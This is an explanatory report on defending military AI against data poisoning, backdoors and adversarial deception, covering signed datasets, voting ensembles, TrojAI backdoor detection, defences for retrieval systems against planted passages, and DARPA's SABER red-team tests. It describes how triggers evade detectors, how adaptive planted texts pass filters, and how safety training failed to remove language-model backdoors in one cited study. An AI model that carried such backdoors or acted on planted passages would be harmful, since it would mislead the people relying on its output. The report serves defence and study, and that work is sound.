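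A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. It reveals changes to the file because altering even a single pixel produces a completely different number. Someone who publishes a list of image addresses can include each image's hash, and users can then hash what they download and discard any file that doesn't match. This stops an attacker who buys lapsed web addresses and swaps the pictures. The NSA says this attack can cost as little as $60 for one well-known dataset.

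An attacker who can also rewrite the list could replace the hashes along with the pictures. A digital signature lets users detect this. The owner of a private key uses it to compute a value from the hash. Anyone can check that value with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. The guidance recommends signing the original data, having each person sign the revisions they make, and checking the database's certificate before each training run.

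A valid signature shows that a file hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it, but not that its content is true. An unedited photograph of an inflatable truck passes this test, as does a false label from a dishonest employee. According to the guidance, content credentials, which are signed details of a picture's origin and edits attached to the file, have the same limit.

Hashes also need a trustworthy original to compare with, and ordinary web pages have none because their owners keep changing them. For such data, the NSA suggests relying on consensus, for example by accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This protects against an attacker with one website, but the Pravda network has more than 190, so developers would have to count independent publishers instead of web addresses.

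### Filtering outliers and controlling labels

Outlier filters look for examples that differ from others with the same label. A simple version represents each image as a list of numbers F(x), averages these over all images labelled "truck" to get μ, and flags the images for which the distance

|F(x) − μ|

is largest. This catches a building labelled "truck". It is much less likely to catch a real truck with a small yellow square on the door. It will probably flag the first photographs of trucks in a new paint scheme, which the developers need more than any others, so it makes sense to have a person look at flagged images before anyone deletes them.

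Filters meant to catch planted text can do worse than chance. One common type measures how improbable a passage is according to a language model, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) cites results for such a filter as AUC, the probability that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5, but the filter scored 0.25 on one collection and 0.12 on another, because a language model had written the planted texts and they read more smoothly than the genuine ones.

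The NSA also recommends adding clean data until the model "forgets" the poisoned examples. This should help against scattered mistakes, but it looks like poor advice against backdoors, which extra clean text barely weakened in experiments by Souly and colleagues.

Labels need their own protection, and under the guidance, organisations should secure user feedback as carefully as the original training data. One precaution is to have two people label each picture without seeing each other's answers. If one of 50 labellers is hostile, an honest partner will contradict every false label. If two are hostile and the software pairs people at random, the chance that a picture goes to both is 1 in 1,225. However, double labelling doubles the labelling work, and a good decoy can still fool two honest labellers.

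### Voting among models that share no data

Some poisoned examples will get through, so another approach limits how much each one can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k non-overlapping parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. Each example's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding one poisoned example affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

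If n₁ models vote for the winning class and n₂ for the runner-up, each changed vote can narrow the gap by two. The result therefore can't change as long as the number of poisoned examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2

rounded down. (The −1 covers ties.) Suppose 41 of 50 models vote "truck" and eight vote "building". Sixteen poisoned examples could at worst make it 25 to 24, so "truck" still wins, whatever the examples contain. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one and adds another.

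Accuracy is lower because each model learns from only a fraction of the data. The last column of the table shows the number of changes at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and covered by the guarantee.

| Data and type of attack | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any poisoning | 50 | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, any poisoning | 250 | 56% | 5 |
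| German traffic signs, any poisoning | 50 | 89% | 20 |
| German traffic signs, any poisoning | 100 | 56% | 4 |
| German traffic signs, false labels only | 50 | 97% | 25 |
| German traffic signs, false labels only | 400 | 96% | 176 |

On CIFAR-10, voting lowers accuracy by about 24 points compared with an ordinary network and guarantees protection against only nine poisoned images, far fewer than the 100 that planted a backdoor in the same collection. Voting does far better when the attacker can change only labels, as when an army takes its own photographs but sends them to a contractor for labelling. Every model can then learn what the pictures look like from the whole collection and needs its own part only for the labels.

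Guarantees may not get much better without better models. If a model needs n examples to become accurate, N examples are enough to train about N/n models, and an attacker who poisons half of those models wins the vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit for any defence and finds that voting comes within a constant factor of it, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. Guarantees against false labels can still be improved somewhat. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses information from inside the models to prove stronger guarantees while splitting the data into fewer parts, but its method requires very wide networks.

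*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples of software commands among 500 copies of a small model, 100 examples each. For the typical test request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples to make the ensemble issue a different valid command. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. But an answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3, because all 500 models have to run, though they can run at the same time with enough hardware.

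In a separate trial with real attacks on 10% of the data, having 20 models vote cut the highest attack success rate from 49% to 6%. Neither result covers pretraining. All the copies start from the same published model, so a backdoor in that model would be in every copy.

### Searching a finished model for a trigger

An army that downloads or buys a model usually can't inspect its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI from 2020 to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers built sets of clean and backdoored models, then ran the research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

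The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when the detector can learn from similar ones. Trigger inversion takes more computing and searches for a change to the input that acts like a trigger. In a typical version, the software picks a possible target class y* and looks for a pattern p and a mask m that minimise

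Σ_x L(f((1 − m) · x + m · p; θ), y*) + λ · |m|

over a set of clean images x. The mask is 1 where the pattern replaces the image and 0 elsewhere, |m| is the area covered, and λ sets how strongly the search prefers small patterns. Making a clean model label every truck a building normally takes a large pattern. If a tiny square is enough, the model probably has a backdoor.

The table shows the best AUC any team reached using trigger inversion to tell backdoored models from clean ones in selected groups of rounds.

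| Task of the models | Rounds | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Detecting objects | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Smaller language tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Recognising malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Generating text (large language models) | 1 | 1.00 |

These figures overstate the method's performance, because the report lists them only for the 17 rounds in which teams applied it successfully. AUC also isn't a detection rate. If ten of 1,000 downloaded models had backdoors, a hypothetical detector that finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would find nine and raise 99 false alarms. In one TrojAI set, half of the 288 models had backdoors, so an alarm was much more likely to be correct than it would be in practice.

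Backdoors with unreliable triggers can escape detection. In the language-model round, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated the backdoored models from the clean ones perfectly. When the organisers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely and fell to about chance in the worst case. That test used only 12 models, however, and in an earlier round on answering questions, less reliable triggers lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. An attacker may still accept an unreliable trigger, because a painted band that hides a truck from half of the drones that pass is useful.

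Trigger inversion also relies on the trigger being small and consistent, so it can be less effective against one that alters the whole image or resembles normal data. Detectors often did well in the round they were built for and poorly in others. The programme didn't cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters, which leaves out the leading models of 2026. Reese and colleagues consider the older detection methods obsolete for such models, because there are too many possible triggers to search, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

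Many false alarms came from clean models with what the report calls natural trojans. A model that learned to recognize cows mostly from pictures of them on grass may respond to grass much as a backdoored model responds to its trigger. An opponent who finds this flaw can exploit it even though nobody planted it, so a defender has reason to fix it.

### Removing a backdoor

Discarding a suspect model is the safest response, but the model may have been expensive to build. Pruning deletes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor, while retraining on clean data is meant to overwrite it. One TrojAI method, called selective amnesia, first trains the model on random labels until it loses both the backdoor and the ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small clean set.

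Reese and colleagues compare three repairs on street-sign classifiers. Two of them leave the model's parameters unchanged. They compare the model's internal response to each new image with its responses to 300 clean images, then either reject a suspicious image or correct the response.

| Repair | Trigger still works | Accuracy of backdoored models | Accuracy of clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% |
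| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the response | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Of the three repairs, pruning did the most harm to models without backdoors. The other two were trained on many models of the same kind that were known to have backdoors, all triggered by a patch, and might work less well against another type of trigger.

The report concludes that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain it is gone. It cites *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study in which safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models and sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely. A model that passes its tests after a repair may therefore still have the backdoor.

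### Answering from separate groups of passages

When a language model reads ten retrieved passages together, one planted passage can override the other nine. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by dividing the passages into groups. The model answers the question separately from each group, so a planted passage, however persuasive, can corrupt only its own group's answer. Software then extracts keywords from the answers, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops the rare ones. The model writes its final answer from the remaining keywords alone.

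With no attack, this system correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, the team could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a limited number of planted passages, usually one among ten. Actual attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, compared with more than 90% without the defense. The system needs extra computing because it must generate an answer for each of ten groups before the final one.

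The method works only if the useful passages outnumber the planted ones. If the archive holds one true report about a small village and three copies of a false one, the method favors the false claim. Processing passages separately could also prevent the model from combining clues that mean little on their own, which puts true but indirect evidence at a further disadvantage against a planted answer.

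### Layered filters and source ratings

TriShieldRAG, by Mohanty and colleagues, keeps the passages together but adds three checks. It screens documents when they enter the archive, ranks retrieved passages by estimated trustworthiness, and has three language models from different companies vote on the answer. Against a standard attack on a large Wikipedia collection, these checks lowered the attack's success rate from 79% to 1%.

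The team then let the attacker adapt. The attacker left the question's exact wording out of the planted texts and gave them plausible titles, and all 500 test documents passed the screening. The attack now succeeded 62% of the time with all three layers of defence and 56% with none. The vote didn't help because all three models read the same passages and were wrong together. In one test, their agreement reached 0.96 on a scale to 1 while the attack succeeded almost every time. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that giving each model different passages makes the votes independent, but using different companies' models does not.

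Other systems rate the sources. Intelligence services have long graded a source's reliability separately from the credibility of each report, and software can do something similar by checking how well a document agrees with others. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) argues that such methods assume planted text will look different, an assumption that fails once an attacker writes the text to pass the rating. Some attacks target the ratings directly. Korn describes planted texts that discredit competing sources, and others that imitate authoritative language and cite a chain of supporting evidence. A rating based on a source's past accuracy and kept outside the documents is harder to influence in this way, but an opponent can build a good record by supplying true reports for years.

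*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) summarises a benchmark of 13 attacks and seven defences that found combined defences worked better than single ones but still left some risk. Such comparisons usually count only how often an attack succeeds. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without each defence. They found that defences sometimes produce the attacker's false answer to questions that the undefended system got right, and that the ranking of the defences depends on how success is counted.

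### Signed broadcasts and independent sightings

Ships could sign their position messages just as archives sign files. However, a standard position report in the ship-tracking system AIS contains 168 bits, and a common modern signature takes 512, so signing every report would roughly quadruple the traffic on channels that are already busy near large ports. Ships could instead sign one message in ten, but then nobody could check the rest right away. Every ship would also need a key, and some authority would have to cancel stolen keys.

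Signatures would stop an outsider from inventing a frigate with a real frigate's identity number, but a crew could still sign a false position, either deliberately or because the ship's satellite receiver has been spoofed. Checking for either requires a measurement that doesn't come from the ship.

Radar can provide a check, although several false signals can still confirm each other, as they did in the experiment by Walter and colleagues. Satellite images gave clearer evidence about the 15 false warship tracks that an analyst could check. Suppose an analyst puts the probability of a frigate at 53%, and an image would show the ship 95% of the time if it were there. If the image shows empty sea, the odds of a frigate fall from about 10:9 to 0.5:9, and the probability drops to about 5%. But the image has to show the right place at the right time. A ship sailing at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres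 in an hour, so an image taken an hour later is of little use unless it covers a wide area.

### How much corroboration is worth

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a brigade has left its base. A source would report the departure 50% of the time if it had happened and 10% of the time if it hadn't, so a report is five times as likely if the brigade has left. The odds start at 1 to 9, and one report raises them to 5 to 9, or 36%. Three independent reports of the same quality would multiply the starting odds by 5 × 5 × 5, giving 125 to 9, or 93%. If the three reports are copies of a single report, the probability stays at 36%.

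Now suppose there is a chance q that an opponent controls the source and makes it report the departure whether or not it happened. The report then multiplies the odds by

((1 − q) · 0.5 + q) / ((1 − q) · 0.1 + q)

If q is 20%, the multiplier is 0.60/0.28, or about 2.1 instead of 5, and the probability is only 19%. Even a source that is never wrong when honest could raise the probability only to 36%, because the 20% chance of planting limits the multiplier to 5.

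| What the analyst has | Probability that the brigade has left |
|---|---|
| No report | 10% |
| One report, or three copies of it | 36% |
| Three independent reports | 93% |
| One report, 20% chance that it was planted | 19% |
| Three reports, each with its own 20% chance | 52% |
| Three reports, 20% chance that one opponent planted all of them | 14% |

The last row is lower than the figure for a single doubtful report because all three sources agree. Honest sources of this quality would seldom all report the departure, but an opponent who controlled all three would make sure they did. Their agreement therefore raises the probability that the reports were planted from 20% to about 95%, and planted reports carry no information about the brigade.

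The figure of 20% is a guess in any real case, and the result depends heavily on it. But the calculation shows that an analyst should first trace the reports to their origins. Doing this for three reports can move the estimate anywhere between 14% and 93%, more than another report of the same kind could. Software can help by grouping articles that share a photograph, a quotation or an unusual mistake, including across translations, and by showing the analyst how many origins it found instead of how many articles.

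### Isolating, rolling back and re-examining

The first sign of tampering may be a failed hash check, a report that proved false or a change in a model's output. The NSA suggests that sudden changes point to an attack and slow ones to data drift, in which real-world data gradually becomes less like the training data. This rule of thumb is weak because a backdoor doesn't change a model's output until someone uses the trigger, and Russia's striped paint could suddenly worsen a detector's results even if nobody had tampered with its data.

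Staff first stop the suspect model or archive from feeding other systems and keep a copy for investigators. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the guidance is to abort the run and audit the whole database for changes.

Next, they return to the last version of the model that predates the suspect data. The provenance record gives the date; without one, they have to guess. An older version is more likely to be clean, but it was trained on less data, and a detector from last winter may not recognise vehicles in this summer's camouflage. They can then retrain without the suspect examples. This takes less computation for a group of models that vote on each answer, because each example was used to train only one of them, and only the models trained on suspect examples need retraining.

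Past reports take the most work. If the system stored which passages it used for each answer, software can list every report that drew on the suspect source, including later summaries of those reports. It can then rerun the original questions without that source. If an answer changes, an analyst has to review the report and warn everyone who received it; otherwise, the conclusion probably didn't depend on the source. Mohanty and colleagues also mention RAGForensics, a method that traces a suspected false answer back to the planted texts in the archive, but it can start only once somebody doubts the answer.

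### The cost of distrusting true data

All of these defences also reject some true information. If the three reports about the brigade are genuine and independent, an analyst who assumes that one opponent may control them all will put the probability at 14% when it should be 93%. An opponent gains as much from that mistake as from a successful forgery, and can encourage it by letting analysts find a few crude forgeries.

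How much doubt is reasonable depends on what the analyst can do about it. Suppose that overlooking the brigade's departure would be 50 times as bad as using up one reconnaissance flight, and that one flight would settle the question. The flight is worth making whenever the probability that the brigade has left is above 1 in 50, or 2%. A claim at 14% is far above that threshold, so it is worth keeping even though it is too weak to report as fact. A strike on the same evidence would need a much higher probability, because a mistaken strike would kill people.

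Keeping doubtful sources and labeling them is usually better than blocking them. The photographs that revealed Russia's striped trucks came from pro-Russian bloggers, whom a reputation filter would probably have excluded.

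## How militaries test AI against deception

Most published success rates for attacks and defences describe one model on one set of images. But a commander needs to know, for example, whether a drone will still find a convoy after the opponent has painted the trucks, spoofed the navigation signals and tampered with the training data. That requires testing the whole drone on a realistic mission. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began organising such tests in 2025.

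### What a test has to fix in advance

A success rate means little unless testers state what the attacker knew about the system. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the agency's new programme will compare four levels of access: white-box, grey-box (partial knowledge), black-box and hidden-box. DARPA doesn't define "hidden-box", but it probably means the attacker can't even submit trial inputs. Running the same attack at every level would show how much secrecy protects that system.

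The test also has to fix what the attacker can change. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation by the programme's manager, marks eight points of attack between the battlefield and the model's output. An attacker could

- stage scenes that end up in the training data
- manipulate the sensors
- corrupt the link from sensor to storage
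- break into the training database
- alter the model itself
- degrade the data that reaches the model in use
- probe the model to extract its parameters or training data
- place a patch or a backdoor trigger in view of the camera.

An opponent with nothing but paint and dummies can use only the first and last of these. An experiment that lets the attacker edit every pixel therefore represents an opponent who has already broken into the system. For this reason, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's call for proposals, treats laboratory results as an upper limit on what attacks achieve in practice. That limit is reasonable for each attack alone, but an opponent who combines several could do more damage than any one of them did in the laboratory.

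Finally, the testers have to decide which mission outcome counts as failure. In an invented example, a drone has to report whether a convoy of ten trucks is using a road. The trucks carry a pattern that makes the drone's daylight detector miss each of them 90% of the time. The drone also has a thermal detector, which misses 30% of trucks whatever their paint, and the software reports a truck if either detector finds it. Each truck then escapes both detectors 27% of the time (0.9 × 0.3). If the misses are independent, all ten trucks escape together about twice in a million passes, so the pattern almost never hides the convoy despite its 90% success rate against the daylight detector. But if the trucks always escape together or not at all, the convoy goes unreported 27% of the time. The testers can find out which case is closer to the truth only by flying the mission.

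Testers can also miss a serious failure if they look only at how often a deception fools the model. Suppose a driverless supply vehicle normally covers ten kilometres in 30 minutes. Three times on the way, it mistakes something the opponent has left beside the track for an obstacle and waits five minutes each time. The model is right about nearly every image, but the vehicle's average speed drops from 20 to about 13 kilometres an hour.

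Missions also fail without an attack, so a test needs enough runs with and without one. If a drone completes 16 of 20 flights normally and 12 of 20 under attack, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND advise starting even earlier, by asking whether the opponent wants to interfere with the mission, what it could plausibly do, and what resources that would take. This avoids wasting range time on attacks that no opponent would attempt.

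### GARD: testing models and defences

DARPA's earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), concentrated on models. DARPA announced it in 2019 to develop a theory of why models are so easy to fool and to find defences that work against many kinds of attack, not just the latest one. GARD also funded a shared method for testing defences, because researchers had mostly chosen which attacks to test their own defences against.

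The tools from DARPA's GARD programme became public in 2021. Armory, from the company Two Six Technologies, runs attacks and defences under the same conditions so that people can compare the results. It works with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that IBM started. The research organisation MITRE contributed APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed adversarial patches in public places, taken from different distances and angles and in different light.

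APRICOT found that patches often lost their effect in uncontrolled surroundings, but some still produced the false detection their makers wanted, occasionally on a model the makers had not used. Later field tests had similar results. GARD did not produce a defence that solved the problem, and defences published since then still fail against attackers who adapt to them.

Like the intelligence community's TrojAI programme for finding backdoors, GARD mostly examined models separately from the vehicles and people around them. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian described testing up to then as "overly focused on the model". In a 2025 presentation, on a slide that cites the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's website, Bastian stated that no adequate tools exist for testing AI under operational conditions.

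### SABER: attacking whole vehicles

SABER, which DARPA opened to proposals in March 2025, is meant to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent in order to find weaknesses. Companies supply the attack techniques, and one of them combines these into a single toolkit. A government team then carries out the attacks on vehicles that other DARPA and government researchers have already developed. The plan has two exercises of nine months each:

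| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Camera, possibly thermal |
| Movement | Predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Red team's aim | Lower average speed | Fewer completed reconnaissance or strike missions |

The ground vehicle has more sensors to deceive than the drone, but the red team can guess where it will drive and put something there. The drone could come from anywhere. In the FAQ, one company assumes that the ground vehicle will be RACER, DARPA's off-road driving system, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer. DARPA reported in January 2026 that RACER had completed its final experiment at Fort Irwin in California.

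Each exercise has four week-long experiments. In the first, the government team uses only existing techniques, as a baseline for judging the new ones. The red team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance. This seems to conflict with the promise of white-box tests, unless the red team has to steal the parameters or receives them only for certain runs. ExecutiveBiz's *CTC, West Point's RRC Partner on AI Security Assessment Tool* describes a separate project relevant to how hard such a theft would be. Its software tries to steal a model to find out which designs and training methods protect it least.

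The plan goes beyond the published experiments in several ways. The red team has to deal with multiple sensors at once, and a person supervises the system and can step in. The exercises include a working pipeline for retraining the model, so the red team can try to poison the training data, though DARPA doesn't guarantee that the vehicle's developers will use the poisoned data. This makes the test more realistic, because a real opponent has no guarantee either. In the drone exercise, the red team could first cut the operator's radio link, forcing the drone to rely on its AI, and then deceive the AI.

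DARPA scores the red team with the formula

R = 1 / (θ_P · P + θ_T · T + θ_C · C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the weights θ add up to one. A vehicle that slows from 20 to 16 kilometres an hour has a P of 0.8. DARPA wants R to rise 40% above the baseline by the end of each exercise.

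The red team could meet that target without making its attacks more harmful. If all three weights are equal and the baseline has P at 0.8 and both T and C at 0.5, R is 1.67. Lowering T and C to 0.24 while P stays at 0.8 raises R to 2.34, which meets the target. Judging how vulnerable the vehicle is therefore requires knowing P.

SABER also excludes generative models. It covers only models that interpret sensor data, so it won't show whether a planted document can get into an intelligence summary. DARPA excludes work on defences too, although the red team will tell the vehicles' developers what it finds.

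### Contracts, but no published results

DARPA hired BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin and the software company Kitware to help attack AI, although headlines describe the work as defending it. BAE Systems received the first known contract. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), a copy of the official notice, dates the award to 1 February 2026, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) puts it at $3.9 million. The same magazine's *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract, and it is leading the work on physical attacks.

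DARPA had expected to start in November 2025. If the schedule is counted from the BAE award instead, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. Three of the four ground experiments could have taken place by early December 2026, but DARPA appears to have published no results from them. Participants need a Secret clearance, and DARPA has to approve anything they publish, so the lack of published results doesn't indicate how well the vehicles performed.

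DARPA states on its *SABER* programme page that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Nothing made public since has changed that. The test of the wrapped Peugeot did not involve a mission that the wrap could disrupt, and nobody has published the effect of Russia's striped paint on truck losses.

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues concluded that the attacks they had studied didn't pose a significant operational risk at the time. But they had tested separate parts of an imagined system. They left decoys for later work and didn't assess an opponent who breaks into the network and alters its data. DARPA's more cautious view, that the risk is unknown, fits the evidence better.

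### European work

European researchers have published experiments on parts of the problem, including TNO's attack on infrared footage of military vehicles and Fraunhofer's digital tests of splinter patterns. In 2023, Sweden's defence research agency, FOI, issued a report on attacking and deceiving military AI. But no European government or NATO body appears to have published a test of a complete system under attack or announced a programme on the scale of SABER.

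The most recent British work, RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, uses five scenarios to examine the political consequences of such attacks. The study, published for the Foreign Office in September 2026, found that a government may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, which could lead it to blame an opponent wrongly. Its recommendations include reviews after serious incidents and agreed channels for communicating with opponents.

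Mission tests would help a government judge whether an attack caused a system's failures, because they show how often the system fails when nobody is attacking it. Suppose a drone fails on 5% of its test flights. Two failures in 20 flights near a hostile border would be unremarkable, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in four. Five failures in 20 flights would be very hard to explain by chance, though bad weather or a faulty update might still be the cause.

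### How far to trust the public evidence

Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce published attacks and succeeded with many, including the computed noise that fools transcription models. They couldn't reproduce others, and they suspect that some published results were hand-picked. They mention this only in a note, without naming the attacks that failed or saying how many there were, so other researchers can't follow it up.

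Results can be hand-picked without anyone being dishonest. If 20 teams each test a worthless pattern, and each has a 5% chance of a lucky result, there is a 64% chance that at least one will get a result that looks worth publishing. The other teams' failures usually go unreported. But a failed reproduction may be the fault of whoever attempted it, as the RAND team's undersized patches on the Jeep suggest.

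Nearly all the public results also come from substitutes for military systems. Researchers without a security clearance have to use civilian detectors and public data, and Zhang and colleagues limited their work on signals to voice recordings partly to keep the report unclassified. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear, because secret training data may make a military detector harder to attack, while a narrow range of training pictures may make it easier.

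Tests on scale models can show the opposite effect from tests on full-sized vehicles. One detector missed a 1:24 model with the Peugeot's pattern less often than a plain model, but it missed the full-sized car more often with the pattern than without it.

An army that finds a working attack on its own drones or an opponent's has good reason to keep it secret. Announcing that a system withstood a test is safer and might even deter an attack. The public record therefore probably contains too few successful attacks on military systems. The academic literature contains too many, but against civilian systems, so the two biases don't cancel out.

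DARPA could publish P for each level of access without describing any attack. Outsiders could then see how much secrecy protects the vehicles. An opponent could also see whether stealing the model is worth the effort, so those numbers may stay classified too.
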